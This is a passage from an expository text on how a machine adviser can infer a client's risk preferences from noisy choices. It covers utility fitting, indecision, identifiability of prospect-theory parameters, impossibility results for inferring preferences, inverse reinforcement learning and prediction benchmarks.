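Here p(A) is the share of the 11 repetitions in which the student chose A, and F_A(t) is the share of those choices made within time t. The condition requires A to be ahead among the fastest answers and to stay ahead as slower answers are counted. If a student chose A six times but gave the fastest answers for B, a few strong impulses towards B might outweigh many weak ones towards A, so the method draws no conclusion.

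If A stays ahead, every combination of utility and noise that fits the data gives A the higher utility. This holds for a very broad class of models, including both noise models above. The errors must average to zero but need not be symmetric.

One question offered 16 Swiss francs for sure or an 80% chance of 21 francs, and the paired question divided both chances by four, to 25% and 20%. Across three such sets, among students with a clear preference in both questions, 9% to 14% preferred the riskier option when the safer one was certain, but 52% to 65% did when it wasn't. The method reached a conclusion in 89% of cases, so these results don't come from a small, unusual part of the data. This is the strongest evidence that the effect is more than noise, at least for students and for questions close to the standard ones.

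Newer valuations support the same conclusion. In *Connecting Common Ratio and Common Consequence Preferences*, McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues (2026) tested 2,102 people with 20 combinations of probabilities. This time the average valuations did show a common ratio preference, which was larger when the chances were reduced more and disappeared for the two smallest reductions. The researchers also estimate that only about half of the variation in valuations reflects real differences in preferences, and that the rest is noise.

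The choice of questions explains part of the remaining disagreement. Echenique and Tserenjigmid simulated one person who followed prospect theory without noise and tried 3,645 combinations of prizes and probabilities. Only 10.5% produced a switch, and in all of these the sure amount was within 20% of the lottery's average payout. Experimenters who look for the effect tend to choose such questions, which are rare in a broad sample.

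The effect is therefore real for many people, but it doesn't appear in all their choices. A machine shouldn't infer probability weighting from a single switch in a client's answers. It should repeat both questions several times and reduce the chances by a large factor, such as four, because the evidence for a real preference is strongest with large reductions.

### Fitting a utility function to noisy answers

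Unlike Maximum Utility Split, Chen and Liu's method can recover from a wrong answer. It looks for the utility function that makes the client's answers as a whole most probable (maximum likelihood). Unlike DOSE, it needs neither a prior nor a formula for the utility function.

They assume that the client follows expected utility and adds an independent random error to the value of each lottery. The errors follow a Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with one longer tail, which leads to the same logit rule as in DOSE, applied to expected utilities. The scale of the errors, σ, equals 1/μ. The utility function must be increasing and concave, run from 0 to 1, and stay below a known maximum slope. The estimate then takes four steps:

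1. The program lists the N different amounts that appear in the questions. Only their utilities affect the probability of the answers, so there is a limited number of unknowns.

2. It divides every utility by σ. The best outcome, which had a utility of 1, now has the value 1/σ, so the size of the errors becomes part of the same list of unknowns.

3. It searches for the values that maximize the sum of the logarithms of the answers' probabilities. The problem is convex, which means that any peak the program finds is the highest one.

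4. It multiplies the values by σ to recover the utilities, and joins them with straight lines.

Extreme estimates of σ are useful warnings. If no permitted utility function explains the answers better than coin tosses, the estimate of 1/σ is zero. If some function fits every answer, the estimate of σ falls as far as the program allows, so the designer has to set a lower limit.

Chen and Liu prove that with K well-chosen questions, the largest error in u/σ shrinks in proportion to:

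1/N + √(N/K)

The first term comes from drawing straight lines between the amounts, and it shrinks with more amounts. The second comes from the noise, and it grows with more amounts because there is more to estimate. If the program balances the two, N grows with the cube root of K, and halving the error takes about eight times as many questions. The questions must also be varied enough to determine all the utilities, or some of the error may never disappear.

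To meet these conditions, they suggest working in rounds. Each round has a varied set of questions about the current amounts, followed by one question that introduces a new amount. Ten rounds starting with three amounts would take 75 questions and cover 12 amounts.

The bound describes how the error shrinks, but it can't be used to estimate the accuracy of a real interview. With the limits on σ from the simulations, one of the constants in the formula is greater than 10⁸⁶, while u/σ can't exceed 100.

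The simulations are also hard to apply to real people. The simulated client has a σ of 10 on a utility scale from 0 to 1, so would choose the best possible outcome over the worst only 52.5% of the time. With 200 amounts and well-varied questions, the largest error in u/σ fell from 0.41 after 200 questions to 0.15 after 1,000. But the true values of u/σ run only from 0 to 0.1, so even the smaller error exceeds their whole range, and the estimate would be useless to an adviser. A client who answered with ordinary consistency should need far fewer questions, but Chen and Liu did not test this.

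Two of their comparisons are still useful for design. Requiring the function to be increasing and concave reduced the number of questions needed, at least when the simulated client's function had that shape. When they fixed σ at a wrong value instead of estimating it, asking more questions barely improved the result.

The model's weakest assumption may be that σ is the same for every question. In Shubatt and Yang's data, noise also depended on how hard the options were to compare. As a next step, Chen and Liu suggest letting the error depend on the lotteries.

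### Noise and indecision

A client who picks different options on different days may be unsure, but still picks one each time. Some people would rather not choose at all. A program that accepts only A or B as an answer can't distinguish these cases. If it also offers "no preference", it needs a rule for interpreting that answer.

*Indecision Modeling* (McElfresh, Chan and colleagues, 2020) tested the usual interpretation that people decline to choose when the options are about equally good. Participants read about two hypothetical patients who differed in age, alcohol consumption and number of young dependents, and decided who should get the only available kidney. Sixty people had to choose a patient in each of 15 questions. Another 62 could also choose a coin flip. The researchers counted the votes for the more popular and the less popular patient in each question.

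| | More popular patient | Less popular patient | Coin flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had to choose | 751 | 149 | – |
| Could flip a coin | 581 | 74 | 275 |

Many people who wanted to flip a coin between two patients leaned towards one of them. In the group that had to choose, the more popular patient got 83% of the votes. In the group that could flip a coin, that patient's share should be about the same if a coin flip meant that the patients were equally good and each flip is counted as half a vote for each patient. Counted this way, the share was 77%, and without the coin flips it was 89%. Both differences from 83% were statistically significant. If the two groups had similar preferences, about 71% of the coin flips would have gone to the more popular patient under a forced choice.

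In one comparison, two patients were identical except that one had three drinks a week and the other had four. People who had to choose overwhelmingly picked the one who drank less, but most of those who could flip a coin did so.

In a second experiment, McElfresh and colleagues looked at why people choose to flip a coin between two patients. They gave each possible answer a score, including the coin flip, and assumed that people usually pick the answer with the highest score, but that random errors sometimes change their choice. In one model, the coin flip gets a fixed score λ, and choosing patient i over patient j gets u(i) − u(j), so people flip when the difference is small. In another, people flip when both patients seem deserving. They fitted these and other models to 20 answers from each of 106 people and tested them on another 20.

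The small-difference model made the best predictions for 27% of people, and the model with two deserving patients for 21%. A neural network did best for 28%, but its predictions were typically poor and it doesn't explain why anyone flips a coin. No single reason for indecision fits everyone, although 20 answers per person are too few to be sure which reason applies to whom.

These were moral decisions about other people, and some participants may have wanted to avoid responsibility for them. That concern matters less when clients choose between lotteries for themselves, so indecision may be rarer there. An adviser can check what "no preference" means by adding a few dollars to one option. A client who was indifferent should now take the improved option. If they still decline to choose, the program should record the answer as indecision and not use it as an equation.

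## What indifference points cannot settle

Repeating a question reduces noise, but it can't separate two models that predict the same answer. The client's price of $42 for an even chance of $100 fits two models from an earlier example:

- **Model A:** The client follows expected utility, and their value function is a power function with an exponent of 0.80.

- **Model B:** The client has a linear value function, v(x) = x, and Prelec's weights with g = 0.39.

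A quantity is identifiable if unlimited data of the available kind would determine it uniquely. If the client prices only an even chance of winning $100, neither the exponent nor g is identifiable.

The models disagree widely about other chances of $100. The table shows the certainty equivalents they predict, using unrounded parameters.

| Chance of $100 | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $0.31 | $16.40 |
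| 10% | $5.60 | $25.11 |
| 25% | $17.64 | $32.14 |
| 50% | $42.00 | $42.00 |
| 75% | $69.76 | $53.97 |
| 90% | $87.65 | $65.85 |

### Questions that separate the models

Changing only the prize doesn't help distinguish the two models. Under both, an even chance of any prize is worth 42% of that prize, so a client could price even chances of $10, $200 and $5,000 without giving any evidence for one model over the other.

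Adding a consolation prize helps a little in telling the models apart. For an even chance of $100 or $42, model A predicts a certainty equivalent of $69.76 and model B predicts $66.36. Suppose the client chooses by a logit rule with μ = 0.2, applied to the difference in dollars between the sure amount and the certainty equivalent. If the program repeatedly offers a sure amount halfway between the two predictions, it needs more than 90 choices to pick the right model 95% of the time. With a 10% chance of $100 and nothing otherwise, three choices are enough.

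Large changes in probability therefore distinguish the two models best. Offered $15 or a 10% chance of $100, a model A client takes the $15 and a model B client takes the lottery. Offered $75 or a 90% chance of $100, they do the reverse.

But this test assumes that utility is a power function. If the utility function can have any shape, expected utility fits every price in the model B column. The machine can set u(25.11) to 0.1, u(42) to 0.5, u(65.85) to 0.9 and so on, which gives an S-shaped curve. To rule this curve out, the machine has to change the prize. Under the S-shaped curve, an even chance of $50 is worth about $36, while under model B it is worth 42% of the prize, or $21. A good set of questions varies both prizes and probabilities, or holds the probability weight constant, as the tradeoff method does.

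### Disappointment and the reference point

A third model fits the $42 answer too. In Gul's theory of disappointment aversion, people give extra weight to outcomes that fall short of what the lottery is worth to them. *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories* (2026) uses a version in which the better of two prizes has the weight

p / (1 + (1 − p) · η)

where η measures the aversion to disappointment. With v(x) = x and η = 0.38, an even chance has a weight of 42%. This model, call it C, prices a 10% chance of $100 at $7.45 and a 90% chance at $86.70. At every probability, it stays within about $2 of model A, so the questions that separate A from B barely separate A from C.

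Small bets on top of a large sure amount distinguish the models better. Suppose the client can have $1,000 for sure or an even chance of $1,012 or $990. In model A, the value function is almost straight over this short range, so the client values the bet at close to its average of $1,001 and takes it. In model C, the $990 has a weight of 58%, so the bet is worth only $999.24 and the client refuses it.

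Unfortunately, loss aversion can also explain the refusal. A client who thinks of the $1,000 as already theirs sees a gain of $12 or a loss of $10, and refuses if losses count more than 1.2 times as much as gains. The overlap goes further than this one bet. Take a client with linear value and undistorted probabilities who always uses the sure amount c as the reference point. They are indifferent between c and the lottery (x, p; y) when

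p · (x − c) = λ · (1 − p) · (c − y)

Solving for c gives the same price as model C with η = λ − 1. For the $42 answer, λ is 1.38, so a possible gain of $58 offsets a possible loss of $42. Certainty equivalents for two-outcome lotteries cannot distinguish this client from a disappointment-averse one, however many are collected.

A choice between two lotteries might distinguish Model C from loss aversion. Under Model C, a 50% chance of $100 is worth $42 and a 90% chance of $54 is worth about $47, so the model predicts that the client will take the $54 lottery. A loss-averse client would have no sure amount to use as a reference point. If they instead measured gains and losses from what they already own, both lotteries would contain only gains, and they would take the $100 lottery because its average payout is higher. But the machine can't observe the reference point, so this test works only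 if the machine assumes the right one.

### Parameters that compensate for one another

A program that estimates curvature and probability weighting together can mix models A and B instead of choosing one. Any exponent from 0.80 to 1 fits the $42 answer when paired with the right g, which falls from 1 to 0.39 as the exponent rises. The earlier combination of 0.88 and 0.74 is one of these pairs, and it implies a value of about $12 for a 10% chance of $100. If the answers are noisy and mostly involve middling probabilities, the estimate can shift a long way among these pairs with little loss of fit.

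Researchers look for such problems with parameter-recovery studies. They simulate answers from a model with known parameters, fit the model to those answers, and check whether they recover the original parameters. *A systematic investigation into the reliability of inter-temporal choice model parameters* describes one such study, in which Nilsson, Rieskamp and Wagenmakers tested cumulative prospect theory. The loss aversion factor λ was hard to recover and was correlated with the curvature of the value function for losses.

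*Probabilistic Risk Sensitivity and Loss Aversion in Cumulative Prospect Theory* (2026) points out that the two are distinct in theory. In data, however, one can substitute for the other. Suppose one client has λ = 2.25 and a loss exponent of 0.88, and another has λ = 1.41 and a loss exponent of 1. Both have a gain exponent of 0.88 and give gains and losses the same weights. The table shows the gain each client needs to accept an even chance of a loss.

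| Possible loss | Gain needed, λ = 2.25 | Gain needed, λ = 1.41 |
|---|---|---|
| $40 | $101 | $98 |
| $50 | $126 | $126 |
| $60 | $151 | $155 |
| $1,000 | $2,513 | $3,781 |

A questionnaire with losses between $40 and $60 can hardly distinguish these clients, although they would accept very different bets on $1,000. One remedy is to ask about a wide range of losses. Another is to use a single exponent for gains and losses, as *Toward Generalizable Estimation of Behavioral Models with Parameter Dependencies* does in a version of prospect theory chosen to minimize identification problems. This makes λ easier to estimate, but if the curvatures for gains and losses differ, the difference biases the estimate of λ.

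*Theory as data compression* (2026) leaves λ out of its models because λ can't be identified without lotteries that combine a gain and a loss. The paper also warns that an unbalanced set of questions can make one model easier to recover than another. A designer can check for this before interviewing anyone by simulating clients who follow each model and counting how often the program identifies each correctly.

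If people with strongly curved value functions also tended to have strongly distorted weights, a machine could help fill the gap by using an estimate of one to infer the other. Qiu and Steiger (2009), in *Understanding the Two Components of Risk Attitudes*, used the tradeoff method to look for this pattern among 124 students and found a correlation of −0.04, which is practically zero. Of the 119 students they could classify on both measures, 52 gave chances too little weight and had a flattening value function, but another 21 gave chances too little weight and had a value function that grew steeper. Measurement noise pulls correlations towards zero, so a weak link could exist, but it would not tell a machine much about one client.

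### When money counts for more in some events

The value of money can also depend on what happens. Suppose a client thinks a market crash next year has a one-in-two chance, and that a dollar would be worth twice as much to them in a crash because they might lose their job. They would prefer a ticket that pays $100 in a crash to one that pays $100 if there is no crash. Another client values money equally in both cases but thinks a crash has a two-in-three chance. The two clients choose identically among all such tickets, because choices reveal only the product of an event's probability and the value of money if it happens.

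The difference matters when the forecast changes. A machine that assumes money always has the same value infers that the first client sees a two-in-three chance of a crash. If it then adopts a better forecast of 20%, it gives outcomes in a crash 20% of the total weight. If the client accepted the same forecast, they would give those outcomes a third of the weight (0.2 · 2 against 0.8 · 1) and would want more protection than the machine buys.

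Lotteries based on dice mostly avoid this problem, since a die roll doesn't change what the client needs. Stock markets can.

### Wants and planning

In each of these ambiguities, the machine has to divide its explanation of the observed choices between what the client wants and how the client turns those wants into choices. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that behaviour alone can't determine this division.

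A reward function R represents a person's wants by giving a number to each action in each situation. A planner p, which includes the person's biases and mistakes, turns those wants into actions. The person's policy π lists what they would do in every situation. A planner and a reward function fit the person if p(R) = π.

Suppose the machine already has the complete policy, so that it can predict every choice and more observation is useless. Every reward function still fits, because for any R there is a planner that ignores R and produces π anyway. Here are four explanations of the client's answers:

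- The client wants money and is somewhat averse to risk.

- The client wants nothing and makes these choices regardless.

- The client is perfectly rational and wants only to make exactly these choices, whatever they lead to.

- The client wants the opposite of what the first explanation assumes, and always plans as if they wanted the reverse.

All four explanations predict the same choices, so which one is true matters only if the machine acts for the client as well as anticipating their choices. If the last explanation were true, the best adviser would lose the client's money. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a theorem by Everitt and colleagues to the machine's regret, which is the shortfall from the best possible result. They show that, whatever the machine does, its regret is at least half of the largest possible under some reward function that fits the behaviour.

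#### Why simplicity doesn't help

The usual response to having too many explanations is to choose the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a planner and reward function by the length of the shortest computer program that describes them both. Their argument has four steps:

1. Applying a planner to its reward function produces the policy. Since this takes only a short extra instruction, no fitting pair can be much simpler than the policy itself.

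2. Short instructions also turn the policy into the absurd pairs, such as "wants nothing" and "wants exactly these choices".

3. The absurd pairs are therefore among the simplest that fit.

4. Reversing both the planner and the reward function takes only a short instruction too, so a person's wants and their exact opposite are about equally simple.

They also conjecture that a realistic pair is more complex than the absurd ones, because it has to specify the size of every bias. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A realistic planner must include details like this. It must also specify which behaviour counts as a mistake, and people disagree about that. When Slovic and Tversky asked about choices that violate expected utility, people gave different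 answers about what was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument.

#### Testing the premises

The length of a program depends on the programming language, so the argument would fail in a language invented to describe the realistic pair with a single symbol. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages by assuming that a few basic operations, such as reversing a sign or finding the best action, have short programs. Ordinary programming languages meet this condition, whereas a language that favoured the realistic pair would already have that pair built in.

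The argument is weaker where it calls the explanations "about equally simple". A common simplicity prior halves an explanation's probability for each additional bit of program length, so a difference of only ten bits favours the shorter explanation by a factor of about 1,000. But the shorter program isn't guaranteed to be the realistic one, so this prior gives the machine a confident answer that may be wrong.

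The main conclusion doesn't depend on the unproved conjecture about complexity. Even if the realistic pair were as simple as the absurd ones, simplicity would be no reason to choose it. The absurd pairs also remain competitive if we count running time as well as length, or if we limit the complexity of only the planner or only the reward function.

The easiest premise to relax is that the machine can observe only behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice, who calls in a poker game against Bob. She may want to win money and think her cards are better, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing and think his are better. If Alice were a program, code that compares the cards would suggest the first explanation, and code that reads Bob's confidence would suggest the second. If she is human, the machine would have to interpret processes in her brain, and someone would still have to decide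 what those processes represent. Asking her is easier, but the machine then has to assume that her answer is honest and that she understands her own motives.

#### What added assumptions do

A few assumptions remove most of the absurd explanations. Assuming that the client prefers more money to less rules out explanations in which they want nothing or want to lose. If the planner follows expected utility with a logit rule, enough varied choices determine the utility function up to its scale. If it follows cumulative prospect theory, such choices can determine the weighting function too. Armstrong and Mindermann call these assumptions normative because they are about what counts as approximately rational behaviour and which wants are likely. The theorem applies to human observers as well, yet people often agree about what someone else wants, so they must share some of these assumptions.

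Data can test part of such an assumption. Answers to questions with different prizes and probabilities can show that a client doesn't follow expected utility, but not whether a model B client misjudges an even chance or really dislikes the risk. Both interpretations use the same v and w, so they predict the same choices.

### What uncertain decisions reveal

With suitable assumptions, ordinary decisions can reveal an exact trade-off. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (Laidlaw and Russell, 2021) analyses a person who repeatedly makes a yes-or-no decision without being sure which answer is right. Its example is a doctor deciding whether to treat patients for a heart attack.

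There are four possible results, because the doctor may treat or not, and the patient may be having a heart attack or not. Only one number affects the decisions, so they set the cost of a needless treatment to c, the cost of a missed case to 1 − c, and the cost of a correct decision to zero. For a patient with a probability q of a heart attack, treatment has an expected cost of (1 − q) · c, and no treatment has an expected cost of q · (1 − c). The doctor does best to treat if

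q ≥ c

If a missed case is nine times as bad as a needless treatment, c is 0.1 and the doctor treats when the probability of disease is above 10%. An observer who sees the doctor start treating at 10% can therefore infer that the doctor counts a missed case as nine times as bad. That threshold is an indifference point, and the observer can learn it from the doctor's choices without asking.

#### How many decisions it takes

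To estimate c to within ε with a probability of at least 1 − δ, it is enough to observe

m ≥ ln(2/δ) / (d · ε)

decisions. Here d measures how common patients are near the threshold. More precisely, a share of at least d · ε must lie within ε of c on each side. If patients' probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, then d = 1, and 185 decisions locate the doctor's threshold to within two percentage points with 95% confidence. A threshold between 8% and 12% means that a missed case is between about 7 and 12 times as bad as a needless treatment. If patients near the threshold are only a fifth as common, the observer needs about 920 decisions.

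Laidlaw and Russell also prove that no method can improve on this formula by more than a constant factor. Halving the error takes twice as many decisions, whereas estimating an average from noisy data takes four times as many. But the method relies on the doctor making no random errors. As with bisection, a single decision on the wrong side of the threshold would break it.

The method cannot infer c if the right decision is always obvious. A doctor whose patients are all either certainly having a heart attack or certainly healthy makes the same decisions at every value of c. So for any ε below 0.25, any method and any number of observations, there is a value of c for which the method's estimate is off by at least ε with a probability of at least one half.

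#### Doctors who ignore information

Real doctors don't always use all the available information. Suppose a doctor looks only at blood pressure and heart rate. One patient's probability of a heart attack is 15% based on those two measurements, but 3% based on the full record. For another patient, the probabilities are 8% and 30% respectively. If the doctor's threshold for treatment is 10%, she treats the first patient and not the second, which looks absurd to an observer with the full records.

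If the observer knows which information the doctor uses, they can recalculate each probability from that information alone. The decisions then follow a threshold again, and the same formula gives the number of decisions. This works as long as raising c never changes a decision from no treatment to treatment, which is true of the best rules based on any fixed set of measurements.

If the observer doesn't know what the doctor ignores, they must infer that too. Laidlaw and Russell show that this is still possible if the rules meet a smoothness condition. Roughly, a small change in c must not suddenly make the doctor's rule much easier to tell apart from rules that use other information. The number of decisions needed now grows with 1/ε², so halving a small error takes about four times as many decisions. The number also grows with the variety of rules the doctor might use.

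Laidlaw and Russell show that if the observer assumes only that the doctor's decisions are nearly optimal, c is unidentifiable even with unlimited data. The observer also needs to know what kind of mistake the doctor makes.

#### How this fits with the impossibility result

The two results are compatible because Laidlaw and Russell make the kind of assumptions that Armstrong and Mindermann consider necessary. Laidlaw and Russell assume that the doctor prefers correct decisions to wrong ones, which rules out reversed preferences, and minimizes expected loss given the information the doctor uses. They also assume that the observer knows how the probability of a heart attack depends on the patient's data.

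The assumption about expected cost matters most here, and Laidlaw and Russell acknowledge that real people may not meet it. Suppose a missed case is nine times as bad for the doctor, but the doctor weights probabilities by Prelec's function with g = 0.65. The doctor then gives small chances too much weight and treats above a probability of about 2.8%. An observer who assumes undistorted probabilities would conclude that a missed case is 35 times as bad. As with the $42 answer, the observer can't separate the trade-off from the weighting using a single threshold.

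### Rewards in a series of decisions

Most behaviour is a series of decisions in which each choice affects the next. Inverse reinforcement learning is the attempt to infer a reward function from such behaviour. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) work out what remains unknown about the reward function even if the observer knows exactly how the person plans.

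For a person who chooses by a logit rule based on the long-run value of each action, two reward functions predict the same behaviour exactly when they differ by a combination of two changes. One is potential shaping, which replaces the reward for moving from situation s to situation s′ by action a with

R(s, a, s′) + γ · Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here Φ can be any function of the situation, and γ is the discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less. The person receives a bonus for entering a situation and loses it on leaving, so the bonuses don't affect which plan is better.

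The other change moves reward between an action's possible results without changing its average reward. Suppose an action has an even chance of success, with a reward of 100 for success and 0 for failure. Rewards of 80 and 20 have the same average of 50 and lead to the same behaviour.

Neither change does any harm while the environment stays the same, because all plans keep their ranking. If the person always acts optimally, their behaviour shows which plans are best, but usually not how the others rank.

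The two pairs of rewards give different values when the environment changes. If the chance of success drops to 10%, the action is worth 10 under the first pair and 26 under the second. Even a tiny change can matter, because there is no limit on how much reward can be moved between the outcomes. Rewards of 1,000,050 for success and −999,950 for failure also average 50 when the chance of success is 50%. If that chance rises to 50.1%, the average jumps to 2,050, or falls to −1,950 if the two rewards are swapped.

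Skalse and Abate measure the difference between two reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1. This difference limits how much a machine could lose by pursuing the wrong one. They prove that after any change in the chances, however small, reward functions that fit the same behaviour can differ by the full 1. The same holds if the discount factor changes, unless actions have no effect on what happens next. Reward functions this extreme aren't plausible for a client who only cares about money. An adviser can exclude them by using one value function for every lottery and limiting its slope, but these are also assumptions about what the client wants.

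#### Which wrong assumptions do little harm

An observer never has a perfect model of how people plan. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, ask which errors still leave the inferred ranking of plans correct:

- An observer who assumes optimal behaviour can't afford any error.

- One who assumes a logit rule can be wrong about the person's sensitivity μ, but about nothing else.

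- One who assumes that the person balances reward against keeping their actions random can be wrong about the strength of that balance, but about nothing else.

If the observer needs only the best plan and not the full ranking, the person's choices can depart much further from the logit assumption, as long as the person takes every action sometimes and the best ones most often.

The result about μ is compatible with Chen and Liu's simulations because the two treat the scale differently. If the observer assumes half the true μ, the inferred rewards double and the ranking stays the same. Chen and Liu fix the utilities of the worst and best outcomes at 0 and 1, so the utilities can't be rescaled to offset the error. In their simulations, a wrong fixed value of σ (which equals 1/μ) therefore made extra questions almost useless. A program that fixes both ends of the scale has to estimate the noise.

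Errors about the environment are more serious. In 2023, Skalse and Abate proved that a wrong discount factor or wrong transition probabilities can make the wrong plan look best, but they expected small errors to have small effects. Their later work shows that even an arbitrarily small error can leave the inferred reward function about 0.5 away from the true one, a distance at which the two are nearly unrelated.

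Probability weighting causes this kind of error. A model B client treats a 50% chance of a gain as if it were 42%, so an observer who relies on the stated probability is wrong about the chances the client plans with. Skalse and Abate leave prospect theory to future work. Their theorems cover the worst case, so typical errors may be much smaller.

They also show that small errors in the observed behaviour can lead to large errors in the inferred rewards. This holds for the logit rule and any other rule in which behaviour changes smoothly with the rewards. Their proof uses people who hardly care about any outcome. Under a logit rule, such people choose almost at random, so a slight change in their behaviour can reverse the inferred preferences. In an interview, such a client would give the same answer to a repeated question only about half the time, even when one option should be clearly better.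 The program should not fit a value function to that client's answers.

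## How well fitted models anticipate choices

A machine can predict a client's choices without identifying the true explanation for them. Models A and B both assign a value of $42 to an even chance of $100, so both predict that the client will choose a sure $50 over that chance. They assign different values to a 10% chance of $100, and only new choices by the client can show which model predicts better for that gamble.

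### Scoring a prediction

Researchers fit a model to some choices and count how many of the others it predicts correctly. They keep the two sets apart because a model with enough parameters can match any set of answers, including the mistakes in them. In cross-validation, they repeat the test, holding back a different part of the data each time, until they have predicted every choice once.

An accuracy of 75% may be good or poor, depending on how well simple baselines do. If 75% of people pick the safer option, a program that always predicts the safer option is also right 75% of the time. Another baseline predicts that everyone takes the option with the higher average payout.

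People's inconsistency also limits how accurately any model can predict their choices. If a client repeats 80% of their choices when asked the same questions again, a perfect model would predict about 89% of new ones, assuming the client is equally likely to slip on every question. If the client is instead certain about 60% of the questions and chooses at random on the rest, the model would predict only 80%.

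Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Completeness of Theories*, combine both limits in a single score:

completeness = (baseline error − model error) / (baseline error − lowest achievable error)

A lookup table that predicts the average answer other people gave to the same question provides an estimate of the lowest achievable error. Relative to this benchmark, cumulative prospect theory was 95% complete for certainty equivalents.

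That score is weaker evidence about a single client than it seems. *How Flexible is that Functional Form?* (2020) points out that the theory may score well simply because it is flexible enough to match most patterns of prices for two-outcome lotteries. The lookup table also predicts the same price for everyone, even though people price the same lottery differently, so a model can be 95% complete on this measure while missing all of those differences.

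### Early tests with robots

In 2020, two groups of roboticists tried to anticipate people's decisions with prospect theory. Kwon, Biyik and colleagues compared prospect theory with the noisy-rational model, then popular in robotics, in *When Humans Aren't Optimal* (2020). The noisy-rational model applies a logit rule to average rewards, so it treats people as risk-neutral apart from random mistakes. Their alternative applied the same rule to values from cumulative prospect theory.

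In a survey about driving, 30 people imagined approaching a yellow light on the way to return a rental car. If they accelerated and the light turned red, they would get a $500 ticket. If they stopped, they would return the car late and pay a fine. The researchers set the chance of a red light at 95% or 5%, and varied how much people knew about that chance and how long they had to decide. Most people stopped in every version.

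At 95%, stopping was also the better choice on average, and the two models fitted the answers equally well. At 5%, accelerating was better on average, but most people stopped. The noisy-rational model can't explain this, because its logit rule predicts that people will choose the better of two options at least half the time. Prospect theory, which can explain it, fitted much better.

The other task was to stack cups with a robot arm. A stable tower always earned 20 points. An unstable one earned 105 points if it stood, but it collapsed 80% of the time, so it averaged 21 points. Most of the 50 people in an online survey chose the stable tower. Ten people then built towers with a real robot, once with each model. The noisy-rational robot predicted that they would build the unstable tower, but they built the stable one in 75% of trials, so the robot often reached for the cup they wanted. With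 the prospect-theory robot, they finished faster and the arm travelled a shorter distance.

These results show that a robot should not assume people are risk-neutral, but they are weak evidence for prospect theory. Kwon and colleagues scored the models on the same survey answers they had fitted them to, and prospect theory had six adjustable parameters while the model it was compared with had one. Expected utility could also have explained why people preferred the stable tower. With a power utility function, any exponent below 0.97 makes the stable tower's certain 20 points better than the unstable tower's 20% chance of 105. Prospect theory with typical parameters (a = 0.88, g = 0.65) predicts the wrong choice, because it gives the 20% chance extra weight and scores the unstable tower at 15.4 and the stable one at 14.0. The robot therefore benefited from parameters fitted to people's choices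 in this task, and parameters taken from elsewhere would not have helped.

de Souza, Chanel and colleagues (2020), in *Predicting Human Operator's Decisions Based on Prospect Theory*, did test their model on held-out decisions. Twenty graduate students supervised three simulated drones that were either delivering first-aid kits to earthquake victims or collecting rocks on Mars. When a drone found something, it reported the odds and asked whether to use one of its eight kits or containers. The operator had ten seconds to answer. Half of the messages had a positive wording, such as a 60% chance that the kit would be useful, and the others gave the same odds as a chance that it would be wasted.

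According to the fitted curves for the earthquake task, operators released a kit with an even chance of being useful about 91% of the time after a positively worded message and 75% of the time after a negatively worded one. They also became more willing to use a kit or container as they used up their supply. The researchers combined these patterns in one model for all operators, fitted it to 75% of the decisions and predicted the rest. The table compares the model's accuracy with that of always predicting "yes", which is calculated from the same results.

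| Task | Stated chance of success | Fitted model | Always "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earthquake | any | 82% | 65% |
| Earthquake | 40–60% | 76% | 76% |
| Mars | any | 83% | 55% |
| Mars | 40–60% | 72% | 59% |

The model did best when the odds were clearly good or clearly bad, where predictions are easiest. For close decisions in the earthquake task, it was no better than always predicting "yes". de Souza and colleagues did not compare it with a noisy-rational model, or with a simple rule such as predicting "yes" above a certain chance, so it isn't clear how much prospect theory contributed. The fitted functions also differed between the two tasks, even though the screen was the same, so a new kind of mission would need new data.

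### Flexible models and large datasets

All of these models start from a theory, but with enough data a neural network can learn directly which lotteries people choose. For *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making* (2021), Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues collected choices on 9,831 pairs of lotteries, more than 30 times as many as the largest earlier dataset. They then trained a series of networks with fewer and fewer restrictions. The most restricted network followed expected utility but could learn any utility function, and the least restricted could use all the information about both lotteries in any way. The table shows how often each model predicted the majority's choice in new problems.

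| Model | Correct majority choices |
|---|---|
| Expected utility with a learned utility function | 81.4% |
| Prospect theory with learned value and weighting functions | 82.3% |
| Mixture of two value and two weighting functions | 84.2% |
| Unrestricted network | 84.8% |

In 1,000 new problems, the unrestricted network would predict only about 25 more choices correctly than prospect theory. Its advantage was largest for pairs in which one lottery was better in every respect, and for pairs that required a choice between likely losses and high uncertainty. Online participants chose the worse lottery surprisingly often when the other was better in every respect, so part of what the network learned may be their inattention.

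In expected utility and prospect theory, the value of a lottery doesn't depend on what else is on offer. Neural networks not bound by this assumption predicted choices much better, especially when they could adjust the value of each outcome to the outcomes of the other lottery. If people do value a lottery relative to the alternative, a client's certainty equivalents may be a poor guide to their choices between two risky portfolios, because certainty equivalents all come from comparisons with sure amounts.

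The mixture model keeps most of this accuracy in a form that people can interpret. For each pair, it blends two value functions, only one of which is loss-averse, and two weighting functions, only one of which gives extra weight to small chances. The blend depends mainly on the largest and smallest outcomes and on how spread out the outcomes are. Loss aversion therefore seems to matter in some choices and hardly at all in others, a difference that a single λ can't describe.

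A network needs far more data than one client can provide. Networks trained on only as many problems as earlier experiments used predict choices less accurately than existing theories. But a program can train a model on many people's choices and then adjust it to one person. When Peterson and colleagues did this with the mixture model, its average squared error for individual choices was 0.058, against 0.063 for prospect theory adjusted in the same way.

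A short formula sometimes predicts choices as well as a network. *Decision-Making under Combinatorial Risk* (2026) describes a program that searches for formulas and tests them on the same choices. The search recovered both expected utility and prospect theory, and its version of prospect theory predicted 82.4% of majority choices, about the same as the network version. The theory itself, rather than a poor choice of curves, therefore seems to limit how well prospect theory predicts these data.

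### Predicting by mental sampling

A model called BEAST (Best Estimate and Sampling Tools), which Erev and colleagues published in 2017, uses neither a curved value function nor a weighting function. It assumes that people have a rough sense of each option's average payout and also imagine a few ways things could turn out. The person prefers option A to option B if

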